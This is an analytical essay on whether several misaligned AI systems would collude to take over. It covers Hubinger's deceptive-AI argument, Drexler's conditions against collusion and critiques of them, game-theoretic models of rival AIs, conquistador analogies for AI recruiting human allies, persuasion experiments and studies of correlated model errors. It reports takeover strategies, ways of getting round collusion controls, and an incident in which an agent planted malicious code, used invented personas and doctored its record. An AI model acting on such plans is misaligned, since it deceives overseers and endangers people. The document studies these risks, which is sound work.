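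Such a revolt would be harder to start among very similar systems, but more dangerous once it started. Suppose each of 100 systems will join once 30 others have. If 29 malfunction and rebel, no others join, but if 30 do, the remaining 70 all join at once. Now suppose the systems differ, so that one will rebel alone, another will join after one rebel, another after two, and so on up to 99. A single rebel can then start a revolt that spreads to all 100, but it spreads one system at a time, so people may have a chance to interrupt it.

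Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes a related scenario in which training produces "greedy" patterns that try to expand their own influence. These patterns can come to dominate a system's behaviour and cause sudden breakdowns. He expects people to avoid medium-sized failures by fixing small versions of the problem, until they rely on automation so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. In his talk, Christiano calls his conclusions somewhat speculative and puts the chance of such outcomes in the tens of per cent.

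### Whether there would be any warning

Hubinger also argued that people would probably get no "warning shot" before deceptive AI systems turned on them. A warning shot here means a deployed system causing obvious real-world harm through deception. A deceptive system with unusual goals may have to act early, before its developer replaces it or a rival AI acts. If all the deceptive systems have the same goals, a replacement would pursue them too, so the systems can wait and act together when they are likely to win.

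The critic thought this required a sudden jump in what AI systems could do together, from barely managing any deception to carrying out a perfectly coordinated revolt. If their abilities grew gradually, there would be a period in which they tried to deceive people and got caught. Researchers might also demonstrate the problem before it caused harm. If people can learn from such failures and fix them, later systems should be better aligned than earlier ones, which counts against homogeneity over time. Hubinger replied that many organisations would probably keep copying methods with known safety problems.

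Another participant defended Hubinger by comparing the systems to sailors planning a mutiny. The captain may get no warning, because the sailors keep quiet until they are strong enough to win. This doesn't require a sudden change, as long as AI systems become good at deception and at judging their own strength before they are able to take over. The critic accepted that there might be no failed takeover attempt, but still expected smaller deceptions, because people deceive each other all the time without waiting until they can take over the world.

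The critic estimated the chance of a warning, assuming no sudden jump in capabilities and no solution to the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. The estimates were 95 per cent for minor damage, 90 per cent for something comparable to a crime such as embezzlement, 60 per cent for major damage, and 20 per cent for a failed attempt to take over the world.

Part of the disagreement is about what the term covers. The critic would count a laboratory failure if it could persuade experts, whereas Hubinger required harm in the real world. The agent that acted outside AISI's exercise falls between the two, since it tried to deceive a real person but failed.

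Christiano thinks how much warning people get depends on what the systems want. A system that would be happy to control one computer for 30 seconds will probably misbehave early and locally. People can learn a lot from that, but they will be tempted to use the incident as a training example of what not to do. Other systems might then learn that small attempts fail, and wait for a chance at something much bigger.

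## The view that collusion is fragile and can be prevented

Even if AI systems tend to resemble each other, developers could choose to make them different. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that this and a few other precautions would keep AI systems from colluding, even if the systems were superintelligent and people trusted none of them. He revised the argument in 2022. In both versions, he treats collusion as one of many possible outcomes and holds that people can make it more or less likely.

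Drexler had in mind asking superintelligent systems for help with problems such as AI safety. An untrustworthy system might give a deceptive answer. Other systems could check the answer, but the usual objection is that they would collude with the system they check. Drexler thinks researchers have neglected this promising approach because of an objection that nobody has properly argued for. In 2019 he quoted Christiano's remark that the case for robust collusion depends on many unstated assumptions, and in 2022 he wrote that he still hadn't seen an explicit version of that case.

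Drexler assumes that developers can build systems that answer questions at a superintelligent level, and that they can control what information those systems receive during training and use. He doesn't assume that the systems are honest.

### Six conditions that make collusion harder

Suppose a company wants a design for a secure computer network. Several AI systems propose designs, ten others look for flaws, and a person makes the final choice. One of the proposers hides a back door in its design and would like the critics to ignore it. Drexler's 2022 version lists six conditions that would get in its way:

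- Many systems have to take part. Each system that the plot needs is another that might refuse, make a mistake or report it.
- One defector can spoil the plot. If any single critic can expose the back door, all ten must keep quiet. If the company instead accepted whatever most critics approved, the proposer would need only six of them.
- The systems differ. Developers can give them different training histories and opposing objectives. A critic with a different history is less likely to share the proposer's goals, and a critic whose objective is to find flaws has a reason to expose the back door.
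- Developers restrict communication. The critics receive the design but can't send each other messages, so they can't agree on a plan once they have seen it. Drexler adds that systems without a shared clock would find it hard to coordinate the timing of their actions.
- Each system makes isolated decisions and sees little of what the others do. Human conspirators often rely on returning favours and punishing traitors. A critic that starts every task with no memory of the last one can do neither.
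- The systems don't share knowledge of their situation. A critic that doesn't know how many others there are, or whether the task is a test, can't tell whether its silence would achieve anything.

Drexler says most of these measures are good engineering anyway. Competing proposals and diverse critics improve answers, fixed models give more stable results, and a system that solves one kind of problem rarely needs to know much about its wider circumstances.

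Some of the conditions help little without the others. Suppose each critic has an 80 per cent chance of hiding the back door (an invented figure). If the critics decide independently and any one of them can expose it, the chance that all ten keep quiet is about 11 per cent. If they are so alike that they always make the same decision, the chance stays at 80 per cent however many critics the company adds. If they are independent but the proposer needs only six of the ten to keep quiet, it succeeds about 97 per cent of the time, more often than with a single critic.

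One reader of Drexler's argument pointed out that dictators purge their inner circles because a rebel in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replies in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies* that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans. Both can be right, because a coup can succeed without everyone's support, whereas Drexler wants arrangements in which the plotters need everyone. The revolt that Christiano describes, in which the remaining systems join once enough have rebelled, is more like the coup.

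However, letting any critic block a design would also block many sound ones. If each of the ten critics wrongly objects to 5 per cent of sound designs, about 40 per cent of them will draw at least one objection, and somebody has to judge which objections are valid.

Adam Jermyn, another participant in the discussion, doubted that developers could meet several of the conditions in practice. Copies of one model might have no reason to betray each other. Many models work over the internet, where communication is hard to restrict. Large language models also all learn from much the same text. He also suspected that one large model would do better than a combination of smaller ones with different training.

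Drexler replied that each of these points shows only that some precautions fail for some systems. Developers could treat any number of copies as a single source of information and use different systems wherever they need an independent check. Even copies can't coordinate around new information they have no way to share. Developers could also save a copy's state and rerun it many times in varied conditions, which would make some kinds of deception unwise. He added that people who hope to align a single superintelligence plan to trust one copy, which he considers riskier than anything he proposes.

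### Containing very capable systems

If a few power-seeking systems can succeed only by colluding, and people can prevent them from colluding, then people can contain them. Drexler stresses that this doesn't require limiting their intelligence. In a later essay, *The Open Agency Model*, he separates jobs such as planning, deciding, carrying out the work and auditing it, but he says very capable models could do any or all of them.

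On this view, adding untrusted systems can make people safer if no system can do harm unless others let it. A superintelligent proposer that can only submit a design needs somebody to approve and build it, which gives the critics a chance to intervene first. In the earlier example of an engineered pandemic, adding systems made people less safe because each one could attack by itself.

The conditions are also much easier to meet inside one organisation than outside it. Company A from the earlier example could use models from companies B and C to review its own model's work, and tell neither reviewer about the other. But if one of the five power-seeking copies had already reached an outside server, company A would no longer control what that copy learned or which other systems it contacted.

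### Whether superintelligent systems would cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, answered Drexler with what he called the standard argument, that it is hubris to think you can get 20 entities much smarter than you to betray each other when they would all do better by cooperating. They might think of a strategy that you didn't. Or each might simulate a range of minds that the others could have, and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return.

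Yudkowsky doesn't think AI systems would need similar goals to collude. Unless their goals are exact opposites, or something equally exotic, they can all gain by working together. Humans would be left out because they can't predict the AI systems well enough to join such a deal. If humans could, he says, they could bargain with a single AI and wouldn't need an elaborate arrangement of many.

Another reader replied that people would stop using any system they caught deceiving them, so each of the 20 has a reason to tell the truth before one of the others does. In an invented example, a system gets 10 for reporting the plot, 100 if the plot succeeds, and nothing if another system reports it. It should keep quiet only if it sees more than a 10 per cent chance that all 19 others will. If it treats their decisions as independent, it must think each of them is at least 89 per cent likely to keep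 quiet. Even if success were worth 1,000, that figure would fall only to about 78 per cent. Superintelligent systems might be that confident in each other, especially if they knew that they all reasoned in the same way. But Yudkowsky's argument depends on such confidence, which Drexler's conditions are meant to make difficult.

Drexler replied that Yudkowsky hadn't addressed his proposal, and that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem". He claims only that some arrangements of AI systems would prevent collusion, so an opponent has to show that none would. Yudkowsky didn't expect a formal proof, and agreed that in some possible set of 20 superintelligences, one would defect. He thought the harder question was which kinds of AI people could train before the world ended.

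Drexler is right that examples of successful collusion wouldn't prove it inevitable. But even if a safe arrangement exists, a developer still has to find it and have good reason to believe it works. Jermyn called Drexler's standard unhelpful for a similar reason. People have to decide which approaches to pursue, and evidence that a precaution will probably fail is relevant even if it isn't proof.

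Drexler considered a worst case, in which superintelligent systems infer from very little information that others like them exist, and all reason their way to colluding. He answered that such perceptive systems would also infer that they faced specialised critics and judges unlike themselves, and would recognise that collusion was risky. Another critic of Yudkowsky's position argues that intelligence helps less with tasks that become harder as the systems themselves become smarter. Predicting another superintelligence may be such a task, because the other system is improving too, whereas a human opponent at Go stays the same.

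Yudkowsky was more willing to believe that relatively weak AI systems might fail to cooperate, but he asked how people could use them to stop much stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler suggested using them for engineering design, strategic planning and exercises in which some systems attack and others defend. People could then build strong defences before any hostile system was ready, and could use far more physical resources than it would have. He said the stronger systems could then plan whatever they wanted, but with limited effect.

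Yudkowsky objects to having AI systems catch each other's deceptions because they would have to be good at reasoning about deception. The AI critics in Drexler's proposal do need some of that skill to recognise a back door that a superintelligence has tried to hide. Yudkowsky would rather build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to reason about minds.

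Drexler could be right that collusion is preventable in large, carefully designed groups, even if Yudkowsky is right that pairs will collude. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early plan by davidad, much of which he has since replaced, proposed having a large ensemble of AI models estimate the state of the world, partly to make it harder for them to falsify the estimate together. In the discussion of the plan, davidad said he found Drexler's case convincing but thought that preventing collusion would take nontrivial design and large ensembles. He agreed with Yudkowsky that for two unconstrained players, such as two AI systems debating before a judge, the chance of collusion probably approaches certainty as the systems become more capable.

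He also wanted to use AI in ways that leave little room for collusion. For example, an untrusted AI could suggest where a conventional program should look for a proof, and the program would check every step itself. A bad suggestion would waste time but couldn't make the program accept an invalid proof.

### Rivals with a reason to strike first

Misaligned systems might also fail to collude even if developers do nothing to stop them, because their goals conflict. The blogger titotal argues that this follows from the common assumption that dangerous AIs will pursue fixed, unlimited goals whatever the consequences, though titotal doesn't necessarily share that assumption. An AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips can't coexist with one that wants to turn it into pencils. Even a new version of the same AI could be an enemy. If an update changes the goal from red paperclips to blue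 ones, the old version gets nothing when the new version wins.

An AI that isn't yet strong enough to take over therefore has a dilemma. If it waits, it becomes more powerful, but people keep building rivals. In titotal's simple model, its overall chance of success at time t is roughly

P(t) / N(t)

where P is its chance of defeating humanity and N is the number of AI contenders, including itself, adjusted for their strength. Suppose P starts at 1 per cent and doubles every year, while N starts at one and grows by half every year. The AI should wait about six and a half years, until it is sure to defeat humanity, and its overall chance will then be about 7 per cent. Now swap the growth rates. The overall chance falls by a quarter every year, so the AI should attack immediately, even though it will almost certainly lose. In this model, an AI that improves slowly is the one most likely to make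 a hopeless early attempt.

Systems could escape the dilemma by pooling their knowledge until they were strong enough to attack together. Titotal doubts that such a partnership would last, and illustrates this with a game between two AI systems. If both wait, each scores 50. If one strikes first, it scores 51 and the other 10, and if both strike, each scores 20. Each scores higher by striking, whatever the other does, so both strike and end up with 20. A third party could punish the traitor, but the only one strong enough would be another AI that wants to destroy them both.

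That result depends on a very small advantage. If a lone first strike scored 49 instead of 51, perhaps because it also alerted humans, each system would do best to wait if it were at least about 91 per cent sure that the other would wait too. The threshold is that high because a system would lose so much by waiting while the other struck. The game is therefore better evidence that such alliances are fragile than that they are impossible.

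Rivals might also report one another to win people's trust, or all turn on whichever system came closest to winning. An AI could provoke a rival into a limited attack so that frightened people would slow down AI development. For these reasons titotal expects a slow takeover to produce many visible warnings, whereas Hubinger expects deceptive systems with the same goals to wait quietly. The argument from rivalry is much weaker if one system can take over within months, before it has serious competitors.

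### Why enemies might still form an alliance

AI systems that want different final outcomes could still form a temporary alliance. The paperclip and pencil systems could agree to remove humans from power first and fight each other afterwards. Their alliance might be short and full of suspicion, but its collapse would not help humans if they had already lost power.

One participant in the discussion of Drexler's argument argued that two AI systems with very different long-term goals are in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Another replied that this overlooks the possibility that humans shut both down. If each system gets 1 for controlling the universe and 0 otherwise, the total is 1 if either wins but 0 if humans stop both. Each system would therefore rather defeat humans and toss a coin for the universe, with an expected payoff of 0.5, than be shut down.

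The first participant gave a good answer, that humans are a third player. One AI could just as well join humans against the other, and a system that partly shared human values would have a particular reason to do so. Two misaligned systems might cooperate because both could gain, but that doesn't explain why they would choose each other over humans.

*A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* explains such alliances by how easily the parties can negotiate. Colonial powers with a long history of war have still cooperated to enslave local people, and oligarchs who hate each other have jointly exploited the rest of their country. In the essay's main example, two rival industrial nations arrive in the territory of a pre-industrial tribe. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation cheat the other in return for protection. The offer is good, but the two nations talk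 to each other far more often, and understand each other far better, than either does the tribe. The nation that received the offer hints at the tribe's dislike of its rival to gain an advantage in their other dealings, and after a few hints the rival understands the scheme. The rival then makes a better counter-offer, and the tribe isn't there to respond.

The final agreement in this story protects the nations' interests and not the tribe's because the nations have more opportunities to bargain, not because they become friends. Superintelligent systems might have the same advantage over people if they could exchange complicated proposals quickly, or hide messages in ordinary text without people detecting them.

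But this explanation also supports one of Drexler's conditions. If fast and private communication lets enemies unite against a weaker party, restricting that communication should make uniting harder. The people in charge of a group of AI systems can decide which systems may exchange messages, a power the tribe never had over the colonists. The essay replies that sufficiently intelligent systems might not need to talk, because better reasoners would think more alike and could predict what the others would do. Even if their methods of reasoning did become more alike, systems with different goals and information could still reach different decisions, so each would have to work out what the others wanted and knew.

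Rival AI systems might also endanger people without ever cooperating. One objector to AI debate compares the two debaters to players shooting at the same basket from opposite sides, where the first to score takes over the world. Their shots may collide many times, but if the shot isn't too difficult, one player will probably score eventually.

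## The view that a few can win by recruiting others or through separate failures

A misaligned system that is too weak to win alone may not need to collude with other misaligned systems. It could recruit helpers that were not seeking power, or several misaligned systems could fail separately and cause more combined damage than people can repair.

### Conquest with local allies

The case for recruitment often starts from the Spanish conquest of the Americas. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020) responds to the view, which he understood Christiano and others to hold, that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world combined to take over.

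Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, hoping to conquer an empire of several million people. He gained local allies who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, but Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. By the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors.

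Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He captured the emperor at a meeting, gave orders through him for months, murdered him, and then took the city of Cuzco in alliance with some Inca generals. The Spaniards kept control even though they later fought a war among themselves. Kokotajlo's other example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and local allies.

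Kokotajlo concludes that a small force with somewhat better technology and diplomacy can occasionally conquer a much larger one, even while its members fight each other. He imagines a war between humans and humans with AI advisers. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge, using the people who obey them to put down the people who don't. An AI could do this even if it were only somewhat better than the other AI systems around it. He expects AI systems to coordinate fairly well, but thinks they could take over even while competing fiercely.

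### What the allies knew

Cortés's allies knew whom they were fighting and had their own reasons to do it, but they misjudged what would happen afterward. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* recounts that once Cortés had won, he asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had helped him. According to Kokotajlo, this violated the treaties the Spaniards had signed. The offer was attractive because part of it was real, and the allies did get rid of the Aztec rulers.

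An AI could make a similar offer to a government that is losing a war or a company that is losing to a competitor. The recruits would only have to want the same thing as the AI in the short run and misjudge how much power they would have afterwards. They wouldn't have to share its long-term goals or be unusually gullible. An AI could also hide its role in the plan, so that its recruits thought they were working for a person, whereas Cortés couldn't hide the Spaniards' role from his allies in Mexico.

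Recruitment didn't always work for Cortés. Many city-states stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan, some tried to stay neutral, and some joined him and later left.

Many readers thought disease undermined the comparison. Macmillan's chapter gives smallpox as much weight as military resources and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlan. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox arrived only after Cortés had fought his way out of the city the first time, that it also struck his allies, and that Afonso succeeded without an epidemic. He briefly limited his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew the limit after reading three history books.

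A critic replied that Afonso's case was too different to support the argument on its own, and that if a takeover needs a society in disarray, people should worry about whatever causes the disarray. Kokotajlo thought ordinary civil wars and rebellions would be enough, because Cortés and Pizarro needed factions willing to side with an outsider. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* supports this view for Peru, where the Spaniards used internal conflicts to form alliances. Such divisions are still common today, so the size of the technological gap is a harder problem for the analogy than disease.

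One reader cited a military historian who describes Native American military technology as thousands of years behind that of Old World farming societies. If that is right, the conquests of Mexico and Peru are weaker evidence about what a small advantage can do, although Cortés still needed tens of thousands of allies.

An AI would share some of the conquistadors' other advantages. Cortés and Pizarro claimed to represent a large state, which may have won them their first audiences, and a model that speaks for a large company could gain authority similarly. Kokotajlo guesses that experience also mattered, since Pizarro could learn from Cortés while the Incas had met nothing similar. No AI has experience of taking over the world, but he thinks greater intelligence might make up for that. Unlike the Incas, people today can read about the conquistadors. One participant in the discussion pointed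 out that Japan faced a similar technological gap in the 1850s and modernised without being conquered, perhaps because its leaders were not outmatched in diplomacy.

The Spaniards' infighting is harder to interpret. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played them off against each other, and supposes that they were united "in the ways that mattered". If shared loyalties explain their success, their example is poor evidence that misaligned systems could succeed without a common cause.

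Having allies might also lead an AI to act sooner. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that a group of AI systems with human support might strike earlier to seize key resources before its rivals do. In the earlier example from titotal's model, the AI did best to wait about six and a half years. If human allies raised its starting chance of defeating humanity from 1 to 8 per cent, it would do best to wait just over three and a half years, and its overall chance would rise from about 7 to about 23 per cent.

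### Whether AI systems can persuade people to help

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

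The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 such workers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The results, in percentage points, were:

| Human persuaders | Their effect, compared with the control group | AI's additional effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
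| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by supplying more information. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the debaters, who by then had received eight hours of coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

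In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI's nor the canvassers' effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months. An AI would have to keep persuading its recruits if it needed years of loyalty, but not if it needed somebody to approve a single change to a program.

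Giving pennies to a respected charity is also very different from betraying an employer. The participants had volunteered for a study and risked nothing by agreeing, whereas a potential recruit might call the police. Suppose, as an invented example, that one person in 100 would help and one in 100 would report the approach. An AI that approaches people one at a time would have a 50 per cent chance of finding one helper before anyone reports it, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding ten. If only one person in 1,000 would report it, the chance of finding ten rises to about 39 per cent. The risk of being reported gives an AI a strong reason to prefer helpers who don't know what they are helping with.

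The agent that strayed outside AISI's exercise in July 2026 sought that kind of help. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used several invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

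### When the rescuer goes its own way

Recruitment requires at least one system to be able to persuade people, while separate failures don't require that skill. In Carlsmith's example, people call on a second company's model to help stop the first company's model, and the second then goes wrong as well.

Suppose company A's model has copied itself onto outside servers and is taking over more of them. Company B's model is also misaligned but has always behaved well. Like the AI in the earlier calculation, it values total power at 1,000, its ordinary work at 10 and failure at −100, so it will seek power only if its chance of success is above 10 per cent. That chance is normally 5 per cent.

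To stop A's model, company B gives its own model control of networks it could not access before, and the engineers no longer have time to review each action. The chance that an attempt by B's model succeeds rises to 15 per cent. An attempt is now worth 0.15 × 1,000 − 0.85 × 100 = 65 to B's model, compared with 10 for doing its job, so it makes the attempt. It has exchanged no messages with A's model and does not rely on its help. It may even keep fighting A's model, because both are trying to control the same servers. People then turn to company C, whose model may face the same choice.

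In this case, people's response to one failure creates the opportunity for the next, which is one reason separate failures might happen close together. But an attempt with a 15 per cent chance of success usually fails. If the models from A, B and C each made one such attempt, and their chances were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 39 per cent. If all three failed, humans would lose only if the failed attempts together did enough damage.

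Using more defenders could lower or raise the risk. Suppose there are five, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being disloyal. If any one loyal defender can contain the emergency, the defence fails only if all five are disloyal, and the chance of that is one in 100,000. But if each receives enough power to cause a catastrophe by itself, a single disloyal defender is dangerous, and the chance that there is at least one is 41 per cent.

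### Competition without a plot

Humans could also lose control without any emergency. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes how in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" here means that there are many powerful systems or institutions and none dominates.

In his main story, companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. They sell people excellent goods very cheaply, so it is hard to prove in court that they do harm. Countries that regulate them strictly fall behind countries that don't. By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down.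 The companies eventually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that keep up with the automated companies instead of being bypassed. Both versions end the same way as the original. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process because it tends to continue even if someone interferes with one participant, and it doesn't matter much which participant takes which step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it can be easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than just one person. Similarly, shutting down one company might only make room for another, so Critch wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as align each system.

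His stories do include some bargaining. In a faster version, three automated organisations that are covering the Earth with factories agree to divide it into sectors. But they make that deal to avoid fighting each other, after humans have already lost most of their influence.

### Whether this is ordinary misalignment

Several readers objected that the systems in Critch's stories are simply misaligned with their own users. If a company's AI served its shareholders and they were running out of water, it would presumably try to get them some. An aligned AI chief executive would also warn the board about the likely outcome. Competition may force companies to produce and invest as much as they can, but it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds, and keeping humans alive should cost a rich economy very little.

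Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. In his scenario, the board has already told its AI to act too quickly to consult the board, because rival boards have done the same. Every board wishes everyone would slow down, but they fail to agree to do so. He accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but thought companies that ignored human values early on could gain a decisive lead.

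The disagreement depends heavily on how much of a disadvantage it is to keep humans in charge. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One grows by 10 per cent a year, and the other spends a little on human interests and grows by 9.9 per cent. After 50 years, the first is only about 5 per cent larger. If consulting humans instead cuts the second company's growth to 5 per cent, the first ends up about ten times as large.

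The objectors are right about the story as Critch wrote it, since he says the companies' true objectives are opaque products of training. Critch himself was willing to call the companies misaligned. But even if every failure in the story is ordinary misalignment, the systems never have to plan a takeover together, and aligning one company's AI wouldn't protect its shareholders from the rest.

### How many systems each case needs

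Recruitment fits the phrase "a few" best, because one copy of one model could begin it and the recruits could do most of the work without being misaligned. The failed-rescue case could involve as few as two or three models if people had given them important enough jobs, although each model might be running as thousands of copies.

The production web differs in that it eventually includes much of the economy, but it still fits Carlsmith's premises, and a few companies could start it. If one company in 100 ignores human interests and grows by 10 per cent a year while the others grow by 5 per cent, it will take about 99 years to become as large as all the others combined. If AI raised those rates to 100 and 50 per cent, this would take 16 years, and the other companies would probably start to copy the faster-growing one well before then.

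## Whether systems with common training share goals and failures

Researchers cannot read a model's long-term goals directly, so they have mostly studied whether different models make the same mistakes and whether one model can pick up another's preferences through training. Both questions bear on Hubinger's argument that similarly trained systems will be aligned or misaligned together. But two models could be alike in both ways and still have different long-term goals.

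### Similar mistakes

Two accurate models often agree simply because both are right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. Pairs chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

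Part of this agreement would occur without common training, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Sharing a developer also had a fairly small effect. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often in the first set and 7 points more often in the second. A shared architecture (the basic design of the network) added about 8 points in the second set. Most of the excess agreement therefore also occurs between models from different companies.

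Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Two of Meta's Llama models, which seem to have a common origin, gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so more than 99.8 per cent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. A company that buys a second model for independence may not know whether it is related to the first.

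Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure that also takes account of how confident each model is. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability, across all questions, that two models would give the same answer if each picked an option according to the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is the level that two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

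For example, two models might each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly and always assign 100 per cent probability to the answers they choose. By chance, both would be right on 64 per cent of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1 per cent, so they would agree on about 65 per cent. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, their CAPA is about 0.28.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for two Falcon models from the same developer and for models of similar size from Meta and Mistral. One Falcon model was a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, and the other used an alternative called Mamba. The researchers compared the models before and after instruction training, which teaches a model to follow users' requests.

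| Pair of models | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon Mamba and Falcon transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Falcon Mamba and another developer's transformer | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Falcon transformer and another developer's transformer | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.16 to 0.17 |

Before instruction training, the two Falcon models were the most similar pair. Afterwards, the Falcon transformer was more similar to other developers' transformers than to the other Falcon model, perhaps because developers use similar data for instruction training. The comparison covers only a handful of small models, and none of the similarity values is high.

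Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. If it continues, using models from several companies will provide less protection as the models improve.

The pattern has practical consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If the firms' choices were unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered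 correctly on 98 per cent of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

Later studies disagree on how much difference the developer makes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) scored how far models' responses deviated on each of 62 tasks. Claude's and Gemini's scores had a correlation of only 0.12, while the average correlation within a group of other leading models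 was 0.90.

Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.74 on the forecasting questions. Models from the same two companies can therefore look very similar on one test and almost unrelated on another, although the versions tested may have differed. A company that wants a second model as an independent check would have to compare both models on the kind of work it plans to give them.

Similarity is even harder to measure in open-ended writing. Some researchers have found models' answers so uniform that they describe them as an "Artificial Hivemind". *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that these researchers used answers to unrelated prompts as their baseline for similarity. By that standard, 20 to 32 per cent of pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas counted as alike. Changing the prompt also reliably produced more varied answers.

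The evidence is much clearer for copies of one model. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 30 copies began building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Other copies shared a queue for computing jobs and sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted only 117.

Copies that reason alike can still harm each other. Anthropic also had copies play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which, as in titotal's game, a player gains by betraying the others, but everyone does worse if all betray. Although the copies could communicate, they settled on the same strategy and all betrayed each other at the same moment, which lowered their scores.

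### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Two models may make similar mistakes only because they learned from similar text. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, one model acquires another's preferences from text that doesn't mention them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They then trained another model, the student, on the numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes chose cats.

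Cloud and colleagues attributed this to the two models' starting weights, an idea summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026). If teacher and student start from the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to produce the teacher's numbers also moves its weights in the teacher's direction. The student can then pick up the teacher's preference for cats. A student that starts from different weights can learn to produce the same numbers through quite different changes, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer in that case.

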